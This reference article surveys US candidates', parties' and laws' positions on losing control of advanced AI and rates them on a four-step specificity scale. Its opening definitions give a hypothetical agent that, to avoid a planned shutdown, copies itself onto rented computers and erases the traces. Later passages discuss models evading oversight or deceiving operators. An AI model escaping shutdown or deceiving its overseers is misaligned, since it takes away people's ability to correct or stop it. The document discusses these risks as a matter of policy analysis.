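# Where political candidates and parties stand on losing control of advanced AI

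## What counts as a position on losing control of AI

Loss of control is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people can no longer reliably correct or stop it. Politicians raise this danger alongside other concerns about AI, including layoffs, chatbots that befriend children, and the effect of data centres (the large computing sites that AI runs on) on electricity bills. To identify who has taken a position on loss of control, one has to separate it from these other subjects and then ask how much a given statement would oblige anyone to do.

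Suppose a company puts an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, in charge of an online service and gives it the server passwords. Engineers plan to shut the agent down for an upgrade, which would interrupt the service. The agent copies itself onto rented computers outside the company and deletes the traces. A week later the engineers notice and cut off the original, but the copies keep running, and nobody knows how many there are. Nobody asked for this or benefits from it. This is a loss of control because the engineers can't switch everything off. If they could, it would be a fault, though perhaps an expensive one.

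Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool, for example to build a weapon. If a criminal orders the same agent to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, the system is doing what its user wants. Some of the remedies differ too. A company can fight misuse by checking who its customers are and by training its models to refuse certain requests, but neither measure does much about a system that acts without being asked. The two dangers overlap in places. An AI that can break into a hospital's network unaided could do so with or without orders, so a test for that ability is relevant to both.

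Near-term harms are those people already feel or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children and higher electricity bills. In most cases the system works roughly as its owner intends. An employer who replaces clerks with software could turn the software off but chooses not to. Objections to data centres have even less to do with losing control, since they mostly concern the sites and the water and power they use.

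A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) until stated conditions hold. On 10 June 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 for something of this kind in *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (City of Bloomington, 2026), which calls for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) until there is a guarantee that such systems will act in line with what people value and need. A data centre moratorium is a temporary halt to building the computing sites. It would probably slow AI development too, but wanting one to protect a river is a different position from wanting a pause because models might escape.

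A kill switch rule requires an AI system's developer, or the operator of the computers it runs on, to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the system. Unlike a pause, which delays the next system, a kill switch is for one that is already running. Under pre-release review, the government or an outside body must assess a model before its developer may release it. Some bills target superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, though not all of their drafters define the word that way.

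### Where politicians state their positions

The obvious place to look for a party's position is its platform, the formally adopted statement of policy that many countries call a manifesto. In the United States, the national parties adopt platforms at their presidential conventions. Parties typically hold conventions only in presidential election years, according to the CBS News article *RNC clears the way for "midterm convention" later this year*. The latest full national platforms therefore date from 2024, and the next are due in 2028.

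Parties do not write new platforms for midterms, according to Axios's *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026). The closest thing to an exception that Axios named was the Contract with America, the list of promised bills on which House Republicans ran in 1994. In 2026 the Democrats held no convention, but Republicans gathered in Dallas in September after the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national governing body, changed its bylaws to allow a midterm convention. They had no official business to conduct there, according to Roll Call's *5 things to know about the Republican midterm convention* (2026).

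Between conventions, the national committees can pass resolutions, which are weak evidence of what a party will do. In August 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) approved one resolution to reform the federal immigration enforcement agency ICE and another to abolish it. AP's *Democrats disagree over abolishing or reforming ICE at DNC meeting* explained that such votes are not binding and do not set the platform, and that candidates would go on choosing their own positions. But Michele Johnson, the Louisiana committee member who proposed abolition, told Common Dreams (2026) that activists can use resolutions later, when the party writes its platform. An AI resolution passed in 2025 or 2026 would therefore be an early sign of what might go into the 2028 platform.

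No such resolution on loss of control is known from either national party. The best direct evidence is the DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026* (2026), which lists thirty ordinary resolutions and twelve commemorative ones. Their subjects range from organised labour to public beaches, and no title mentions AI. However, a title may not reveal what a resolution is about, as one of the thirty only urges Congress to pass a bill identified by number. The list also covers just one meeting, so members may have proposed AI resolutions at others. The evidence for the RNC is thinner, and the lack of a known AI resolution there is far from proof that none exists.

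Other evidence also suggests that the Democrats had no settled position on AI. In January 2026 they had a new House commission on AI policy, and Axios reported in *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) that advocacy groups were already attacking its leaders for their ties to large technology companies. The party was divided between a populist position focused on workers and data centres and one friendlier to the industry. In May an Axios writer asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what Democrats would do differently on AI if they won Congress, "even just something small", and he replied that they would hold hearings. Axios concluded in August that the party had still not set out its vision for AI. By 13 November, after the midterms, one Democratic group had begun looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the next presidential election, ABC News reported in *Democratic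 political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028* (2026).

State parties have been more active on AI, because some of them adopt platforms and resolutions in midterm years. Texas Democrats approved a platform in June 2026 that calls for a pause on new data centres until the state has stronger regulations, the San Antonio Current reported. At the Texas Republican convention the same month, a committee first drafted a broad set of priorities that included regulating AI and guarding against "surveillance overreach". Almost all of them were dropped over successive sessions, and the final document mentions data centres only in a demand that they stop using fresh water. The Republican Party of Texas had also passed its *Resolution Opposing Federal Ban on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a protest against a clause in a 2025 federal bill. In Hawaii, the Democratic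 Party of Hawaiʻi (2026) listed one resolution to prohibit data centres statewide and another for AI transparency and accountability legislation. These are positions on AI, and some are quite firm, but they concern data centre construction, water, disclosure and the division of power between Washington and the states. A party could meet every one of these demands without doing anything about AI systems that people cannot stop.

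Individual candidates state their views on websites, in bills, in speeches and in debates. These sources are not equally good evidence. A reader can check a bill's text to see who must do what, although introducing a bill takes its sponsor little effort. A campaign website has room for detail, but the campaign can rewrite it at any time. Speeches show what a candidate wants an audience to remember. Debate answers are the hardest to interpret because they depend on what the moderator asks, and a candidate who never mentions loss of control may never have been asked about it. Answers to advocates' questions are limited in the same way. The Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, published a guide for the 2026 midterms with five questions for voters to ask candidates and green, yellow and red ratings for the replies. The questions cover communities' say over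 AI, regulation, job loss, company accountability and children, so a candidate could probably get five green ratings without mentioning loss of control.

### A four-step scale

Statements from such different places need a common measure. The scale below is this reference's own sorting tool and has no standing outside it.

1. The candidate mentions the risk that people lose control of AI.
2. The candidate calls for guardrails, oversight or safety in general terms.
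3. The candidate names a policy instrument, such as a pause, a kill switch or pre-release review.
4. The instrument has a trigger (the event that sets it off), a responsible body and a penalty.

A commitment names an action the candidate would take or vote for, rather than only expressing concern. In practice, commitments begin at step 3. A call for "guardrails" falls below that because it is compatible with almost any later vote. To count at steps 3 and 4, a policy must address loss of control, though it can address other issues too. A plan to make data centres pay for their own power lines is therefore not on the scale, however good or detailed it is.

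The scale measures how specific a position is. It doesn't measure whether the policy is wise, whether the candidate means it or whether Congress would pass it, so a bad policy can reach step 4. The scale also doesn't cover candidates who argue that the danger is imaginary or that regulation would be worse. Those are positions too, but they have to be described in words.

The Bloomington resolution comes from a city council, not a candidate, but it illustrates the boundary between steps 3 and 4. It belongs at step 3. The council named a policy instrument and the guarantee that would end it, but the resolution's published summary does not say who would judge whether the guarantee had been met or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

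### An example: Elijah Manley's page on AI

Elijah Manley ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for Florida's 20th district on 18 August 2026. He came third of five with 9,377 votes, or 13.93%, according to the Florida Division of Elections' *2026 Primary Election* (2026). Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a sitting member of Congress, won with 45.3%. She had been elected in the 25th district in 2024, but the state had since changed the boundaries, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Debbie Wasserman Schultz (D) defeated Luther Campbell (D)* (2026). Semafor's *Another House Republican loser, and three other primary takeaways* attributed the outcome to the new map and to a failed effort to unite Black voters behind one candidate, and added that some progressives had decided Manley could not win. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the result about how voters regard loss of control. Manley's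 page is worth examining closely because it is long and specific, and mixes nearly every complaint about AI.

Elijah Manley warns in the opening paragraphs of his campaign page *AI Safety* that the leading systems have begun to behave in ways that the engineers who built them "cannot fully predict or shut off". He cites no incident for this. Under a heading on catastrophic risk, he warns that models are close to being able to act outside their developers' control. Two of his proposals also concern loss of control. He wants companies to test whether a model can "slip outside human control", and to report any system they catch deceiving its operators.

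Manley gives more space to misuse than to loss of control, often discussing both in the same sentences. The heading on catastrophic risk covers attacks on hospitals and the power grid, and people who use AI to help them build biological or chemical weapons. Elsewhere he writes about faked videos of candidates and cloned voices used to empty a retiree's bank account. Most of the rest is about near-term harms, including wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, a Michigan system that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, insurers that deny care by algorithm, the loss of entry-level office jobs, and companion chatbots for teenagers. Only one of his thirteen headings on problems deals with loss of control, and it also covers weapons and hacking.

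Some statements are hard to classify. Manley wants tests of whether a model can carry out large cyberattacks "on its own", which could mean an attack that a criminal starts and leaves running, or one that nobody ordered. He also wants tests of whether a model can speed up the development of more dangerous systems. That is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. This would count as a position on loss of control if he is worried that people will be unable to keep up, but he does not say so, and his wording could also describe people using AI as a tool.

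His promises are easier to place.

| Promise | Danger it addresses | Trigger | Responsible body | Penalty | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety testing before release | Loss of control and misuse | A model fails, or a company skips the tests or lies | A federal agency built on the existing AI safety institute | The agency holds or withdraws the model; fines scale with global revenue | 4 |
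| Incident reports | Loss of control and misuse | Theft of a model, a dangerous capability found after launch, deception of operators | A designated federal office | None specific to late or missing reports | 3 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Loss of control and misuse | An employee or contractor reports a danger | None named | None named | 3 |
| Screening of orders for genetic material | Misuse | A customer places an order | None named | None named | Off the scale |
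| Slower data centre growth | Mainly jobs, bills and host towns | No national plan exists yet | "The government" | None named | Off the scale |

The first promise qualifies as step 4. It would apply only to companies with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly training costs above $1 billion. Each would test its most capable models for listed dangers and open them to at least one independent evaluator. The government would fund the evaluators and could assign them, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. The agency could act only on defined violations, and companies could take it to court. This is the most specific part of the platform of Manley, a progressive challenger, and much of it resembles a policy framework published in June 2026 by Anthropic, one of the AI companies the promise would regulate. Manley says the framework has the same $500 million threshold, penalties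 tied to global revenue, and a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails independent testing.

Step 4 leaves a lot unsettled. Manley gives no figure for the fines and no pass mark for the test of human control, though the pass mark would determine how often the agency used its power. He also requires testing only from public release, so a model used only inside a company could escape before anyone had to test it. In the case of the agent that copied itself onto rented computers, the agency could order the company to take its model off the market, but the copies would keep running. Manley does not call for a mandatory way to shut models down, or for a pause.

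He rejects a blanket moratorium on data centres but wants their growth to be "very slow" until there is a national plan. He calls them the physical bottleneck on AI's growth and argues that slowing them allows more time to prepare, an argument that supporters of a pause might also make. But in exchange for faster building, he wants companies to make firm commitments to displaced workers and to the towns that host the sites. A company could meet those terms in full and build as fast as it liked without making its models any easier to stop.

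## American platforms and presidential campaigns before 2025

A page like Manley's would have been unusual in any American campaign before 2025. In their 2020 and 2024 platforms, the two main parties described AI as an industry to promote, a military technology, or a source of fraud and discrimination, but they did not discuss systems that people cannot stop. Two presidential candidates did raise AI as a danger to humanity, but neither came close to winning. Zoltan Istvan ran in 2016 for a party he had founded, and Andrew Yang ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020.

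### Two early warnings

Istvan is a journalist and futurist who founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014. Transhumanists want to use technology to change the human body and, above all, to defeat death. He ran mostly to publicise the movement, according to Engadget's *What the Transhumanist candidate learned from the election* (2016). In the third of his platform's twenty points, he wanted the government to do more about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity. He listed AI first among his examples, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war.

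In December 2015 Istvan took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol. Its fourth article lists "rogue artificial intelligence" among the risks that everyone, including sentient AIs, must take every reasonable precaution to prevent. This plainly refers to loss of control, and Istvan called for policies against it without naming one, so he reaches step 2 of the four-step scale.

His other remarks are harder to reconcile with that. In Motherboard's *We Must Destroy Nukes Before an Artificial Intelligence Learns to Use Them*, a column he wrote as a candidate, he worried about a "Terminator scenario" and wanted to dismantle all nuclear weapons. But the danger he went on to describe was misuse by a government in a contest between states, where the first country to build a superintelligent AI could probably break and rewrite every nuclear code on the planet. In another article, quoted in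 *Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, he wanted AI to "belong exclusively to America". A country racing to build AI first has less time to make sure it can control what it builds. Dismantling nuclear weapons would limit the damage an escaped AI could do, but it wouldn't help anyone stop one, so the proposal does not move him to step 3.

Yang, a former technology executive, ran mainly on automation and jobs. MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018) described his mission as preparing America for automation, and his favourite topic as universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. His clearest warning is in Yang 2020's *Department of Technology*, a policy page on the campaign's website. He wrote that technology could "destroy humanity", if experts such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were to be believed, and that even its developers did not fully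 understand how it worked. He wanted the government to monitor innovation without stopping it, so that people would not pass "a point of no return".

An earlier version of the page seems to have said that automation and AI, rather than technology in general, might destroy humanity. *Andrew Yang Policy on REGULATE AI AND OTHER EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES* (Sherman A1, 2019), posted by a user of the forum Democratic Underground in June 2019, contains a copy with that wording.

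Yang promised a federal Department of Technology, based in Silicon Valley and led by a cabinet secretary, that would start with AI. It would monitor new technology, assess the risks and draw up guidance. The Yang campaign's *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy* added a plan to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995. These proposals barely qualify for step 3, because a president can ask Congress to create a department and one of Yang's stated goals for it was to keep threats to humanity from developing without oversight. But he did not explain how an AI might destroy anyone, and he listed no power to stop a company whose model looked dangerous.

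Andrew Yang suspended his campaign on 11 February 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Andrew Yang presidential campaign, 2020*. Even sympathetic writers later remembered his economic message rather than his warning about AI. In October 2025, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested in Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* that Democrats could revive Yang's and Elizabeth Warren's 2020 messages about taxing technology companies and billionaires and giving the money to young people who could not afford housing or healthcare.

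### The 2020 platforms

The platform of the Democratic Party (2020) ran to more than 42,000 words, according to Ballotpedia's *The Democratic Party Platform, 2024*. Three passages mention AI:

- Democrats promised federal research money that would create jobs in AI, among other industries.
- They promised to invest in military technology "from cyber to space, and artificial intelligence to unmanned systems".
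- In a section on technology and diplomacy, they wanted "rules of the road" for cyberspace, AI and synthetic biology to catch up with the pace of innovation.

Only the passage on rules of the road addresses risk, and the risk it describes is mostly political. Democrats described a "race to the bottom" in which countries hostile to democratic values shape the future, and promised to hold new products to law, ethics and civil liberties. A few paragraphs later they were more specific about biology, promising "appropriate safety standards for any work that involves dangerous pathogens". They also called climate change, but not AI, an "existential threat". Because the call for rules of the road is so general, it qualifies for step 2 but no higher.

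The Republicans wrote no new platform that year. They kept the one from 2016 because of the pandemic, NBC New York reported.

### Biden's order and the promise to repeal it

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave the parties something to disagree about by the 2024 election. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Much of this one concerned everyday uses of AI. By the summer of 2024, its results included guidance for agencies that use AI in high-risk decisions, such as those about government benefits, and a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes (Defense One, 2024).

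The part of the order most relevant to loss of control directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order gave three examples of how such a model might pose a serious risk: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

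A federal order already covered loss of control a year before the 2024 election. It required companies to tell the government what they were doing and what their tests had found, but it gave nobody the power to block a release. The order belongs at step 3 because it had a trigger and a responsible body but set no penalty of its own. Biden was running for re-election on this record until he withdrew in July 2024.

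Donald Trump had promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal the order, Defense One reported. The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its platform, in a two-sentence passage on AI. Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They also supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*, covered the technology promises in both parties' platforms and listed no other Republican promises on AI.

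The only danger mentioned in either sentence is the order itself, so the platform cannot be placed on the scale. Its promise to repeal the order still affected loss of control, because repeal would end the reporting duty along with the rules on benefits and discrimination, and Republicans offered no other way for the government to learn what companies' safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

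The public argument over repeal was mostly about other things. According to the Washington Examiner, critics thought the order was too strict and feared it would make the United States lose its lead over rivals such as China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that acting alone had turned AI into a partisan issue and derailed bipartisan work on legislation. It's hard to know whether Congress would have passed anything, but a law would have been harder to undo. Trump could revoke the order with a signature, whereas repealing a law would have taken a vote.

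Defenders of the order talked mainly about workers, small businesses, consumers and civil rights. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* also accused think tanks allied with Trump of planning to let the companies that build and profit from AI judge its safety. Who judges safety matters a great deal for a model that might escape, but it also matters for biased hiring software, and the two sides could argue about it without saying which they were worried about.

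### The Democratic platform of 2024

Democratic delegates approved their party's platform in August 2024. The text still referred repeatedly to Biden's "second term", as PBS's *Platform approved by Democrats still mentions Biden's second term* reported, because the party had finished it before he withdrew and Vice President Kamala Harris took his place. This time AI had its own section, seven paragraphs long, after several on children's online safety, privacy and competition.

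Democrats first listed the harms that concerned them, which were cloned voices, fraud, bias and damage to democracy. They promised to ban voice impersonations, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and add protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transport. They also took credit for Biden's order. Their summary of it covered safety standards, privacy, civil rights, workers and competition, but omitted the reporting requirement and models that evade human control. Elsewhere in the platform, they mentioned intimate images made with AI and repeated the phrase "rules of the road" in a passage on the military.

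Democrats came close to the subject in two sentences. In one, they credited the administration with creating the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was to set standards for testing powerful models before their public release. In the other, they promised to invest in the institute so that it could produce "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities". Those capabilities could well include escaping human control, but Democrats did not say so, and a list of dangerous capabilities might just as easily cover only weapons and hacking.

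The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) pointed out that, apart from the ban on voice impersonations, the platform's promises seemed to have no means of enforcement. The group, which wanted binding safety laws, added that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to prevent food poisoning or keep aircraft in the air. This is a fair reading of the text. Democrats promised testing standards but did not promise to require companies to undergo testing, which falls short of pre-release review. That leaves the platform at step 2. It could arguably reach step 3 if "dangerous capabilities" included escape, but it could not go higher because it had no trigger or penalty.

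Some Democrats in Congress had already gone further. The Center for AI Policy quoted Representative Don Beyer of Virginia as saying that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity was too serious to ignore. It also named four Democratic senators who had acknowledged the need for mandatory third-party evaluations. The group concluded that the party was "clearly aware" of the possibility of catastrophe. Its evidence shows that several members were aware, so the gap in the platform looks more like a choice about what to campaign on than ignorance.

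Harris and the Democratic Party barely mentioned AI at their 2024 convention, according to GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?*, which looked to the party platform for signs of what she might do. GZERO counted three mentions of AI in the platform, but the lines it quoted come from the 2020 version, so its readers would not have learned about the new section in the 2024 platform.

### Why candidates said so little

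Public opposition to regulating AI does not explain the silence. In a late July 2024 poll of 1,161 voters by Tech Policy Press and YouGov, 61% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and only 8% preferred less regulation, Miller and Iyer reported. Support for more regulation was 72% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans, so the Republican platform differed from what a narrow majority of the party's voters wanted. The Center for AI Policy cited a June poll in which 75% of voters preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

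But people may not vote on the opinions they give pollsters. Miller and Iyer judged, without measuring it, that technology policy was unlikely to bring many people to the polls or change their choice of candidate. The results they and the Center for AI Policy reported do not show how AI ranks against issues such as inflation or immigration, or separate loss of control from other worries about AI. If Miller and Iyer were right, a candidate had little to gain from raising a danger that most voters had not yet connected with their own lives.

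Campaigns also had a more immediate interest in using AI themselves. In *Democrats race to design ways to best use AI in 2024 campaign*, Subramanian (2024) described the parties competing to make the best use of it. Many people feared that someone would use AI to manipulate the election, but a year later Schneier and Sanders called that worry "rather quaint". By the summer of 2026, the political incentives had changed considerably, and candidates such as Manley were publishing detailed plans for AI safety.

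## The first candidates to run on AI safety laws, 2025 to June 2026

In 2025 California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. The lawmakers who wrote them, state senator Scott Wiener and Assembly member Alex Bores, then ran for Congress in San Francisco and Manhattan. Wiener and Bores could point to duties that companies already had or soon would have, whereas Yang and Istvan had only been able to say what they would do about dangerous AI.

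### What the two laws require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It was a weaker sequel to a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

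The amended New York law closely follows California's. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and both put most of their duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They also define the harm in the same words, as one can see by comparing the bill published by the New York State Senate with the copy of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

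- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item is loss of control. The second can be too, if nobody ordered the attack.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Its framework must cover the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". These last two requirements cover the period before public release, which Manley's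 plan leaves out.

Both laws have narrow rules on reporting incidents. A loss of control, or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer and the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agent that copied itself onto rented computers and deleted the traces deceived a customer rather than its developer, so the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

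The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would probably have covered the case. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if the behavior is evidence of an increased risk of severe harm.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
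| Deaths or serious injuries that count as severe harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Evading control | Developers must test for it | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

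The amendments made loss of control more prominent in the definitions but removed the one provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Both laws reach step 4 on the four-step scale because each has triggers, a responsible body and penalties, but they mostly require paperwork. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns the company, but it doesn't bar the developer from operating a model that has failed the company's own safety tests.

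### A Senate bill and a call for prohibition

At the end of September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill also reaches step 4, although it does not require models to pass the tests before release.

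Hawley and Blumenthal defined a "loss-of-control scenario" in the bill. The definition covers a system that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms, which is the clearest case of losing control, but also one that merely breaks its operators' rules or acts outside the scope they intended. Under that wording, a chatbot that ignores an instruction would qualify, even if its operator could switch it off immediately.

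In October the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement belongs at step 3 because it sets conditions but doesn't specify who would judge them or any penalty. A candidate who endorsed it would still be going much further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which allow a company to build superintelligence as long as it publishes its safety plans and follows them.

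### What Bores ran on

Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in October 2025. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress, and the district is so Democratic that the primary would very likely decide the seat. Bores raised $1.2 million in the first 24 hours, according to Quartz.

He had already mentioned loss of control as a legislator, in a joint statement with state senator Andrew Gounardes, his partner on the RAISE Act. The statement from Gounardes's office, *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, cited a warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI", along with hacking, biological attacks and effects on jobs. Bores was more direct in May 2026, when journalists asked him how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. In the New York Editorial Board's *Alex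 Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he declined to give a number but called the probability "high enough that it should be a real concern of the federal government". He said a 10% risk of human extinction, which he described as the median answer of AI researchers, seemed reasonable. He also worried that AI would remain in the hands of five billionaires, "insofar as they still have control".

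That last remark was an aside, and the 43-point platform Bores released in February 2026 had a similar balance. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) described proposals on children's safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centres and jobs before those on frontier AI. For frontier AI, he wanted independent safety testing of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and common standards with allies to prevent an arms race. A blogger's summary, *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), adds that he wanted a national version of the RAISE Act, more money for the federal centre that evaluates AI models, and contingency plans for catastrophic risks.

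A national RAISE Act would be a step 4 commitment, with the same limits as the state law. Independent testing could do more to prevent an escape, but neither summary includes what would happen to a model that failed, so that promise stays at step 3. Bores thought the New York law "doesn't go far enough". He called it the strongest AI safety law in the country and said he was embarrassed for the country that this was so. He argued for the law in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, saying that competition pressures companies to skip safety steps and that common minimum standards would relieve that pressure.

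In April Bores added the "AI dividend", a plan for responding to job loss. His *AI Is Moving Fast* listed three kinds of trigger: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, or a jump in productivity without matching job growth. Once a trigger was met, the plan would fund direct payments to Americans, retraining, and public bodies that oversee AI. He gave no figures for the triggers or the payments.

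Part of the money would come from a tax on tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, and part from ending tax breaks for AI investment that replaces workers. The government would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price well above the current one. For example, if a share trades at $100, a warrant to buy it at $500 pays nothing unless the price passes $500, and at $800 it is worth $300. Bores expected AI companies to reach such prices only if they succeeded in replacing human labour, which is when people would most need the money. But share prices might not rise that far even then, because a company could put many people out of work while competition kept its profits low. The plan would also give the government a financial interest in the success of companies it was supposed to restrain.

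The dividend falls outside the scale, except for the share that would fund oversight. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) interpreted it as an appeal to voters' growing anxiety about work. The candidate most closely identified with AI safety was therefore also campaigning on jobs, so it's hard to tell which issue his supporters were voting for.

### The super PACs

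A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated super PACs, was set up to oppose it. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, but a spokesman told CNBC that the money was restricted to educating the public about AI policy. The press often called the two sides "OpenAI-linked" and "Anthropic-linked", labels that don't distinguish a company's money from that of its executives, investors and employees.

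By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million and Public First Action $20 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The two groups said they had raised more than $200 million in total, so most of the money was still available for the later primaries and the general election. CNBC compared them to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $200 million on candidates of both parties in 2024. Congress later passed a major bill that the cryptocurrency industry wanted.

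Bores was Leading the Future's main target. The network and its affiliate Think Big spent roughly $8 million against him, while groups linked to Anthropic and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent around $18 million for him, according to the Politico tally in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). WYSU gave a higher total for all AI and technology groups, more than $29 million. Larsen's share of the $18 million was $3.3 million, so the groups linked to Anthropic spent nearly $15 million. If all of that came from Public First's network, this primary accounted for around three quarters of the network's total spending by the end of June.

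Many of the two networks' advertisements don't mention AI. Some of the ads in the fight over Bores did, which was unusual. In an early one, his opponents warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". But by February Leading the Future had put $1 million into an ad about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Bores has said he left over that work, and one of Leading the Future's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Focusing on that job makes sense if the aim is to win seats. Donors care how a member of Congress will vote on AI, but ads have to persuade people who are mostly thinking about other things, and Manhattan Democrats were more likely to turn against a candidate over ICE than over rules for AI developers. Polls showed that most voters wanted more regulation, so attacking Bores's safety law might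 even have helped him.

The two networks disagree less about federal law than their spending suggests. Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of differing state rules. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that the group was not against state laws and supported the RAISE Act in its amended form. The group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws with federal law, known as preemption. Yet its head, Brad Carson, said that with a comprehensive federal law, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". The practical question is how much a federal law would have to contain before states gave up their own.

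OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked Congress to build a national law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and outside assessors on which everything else would depend. If Congress settled preemption first, states could lose their powers before anyone had decided how to test whether a model can escape. Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on aviation safety, the framework that Manley later drew on.

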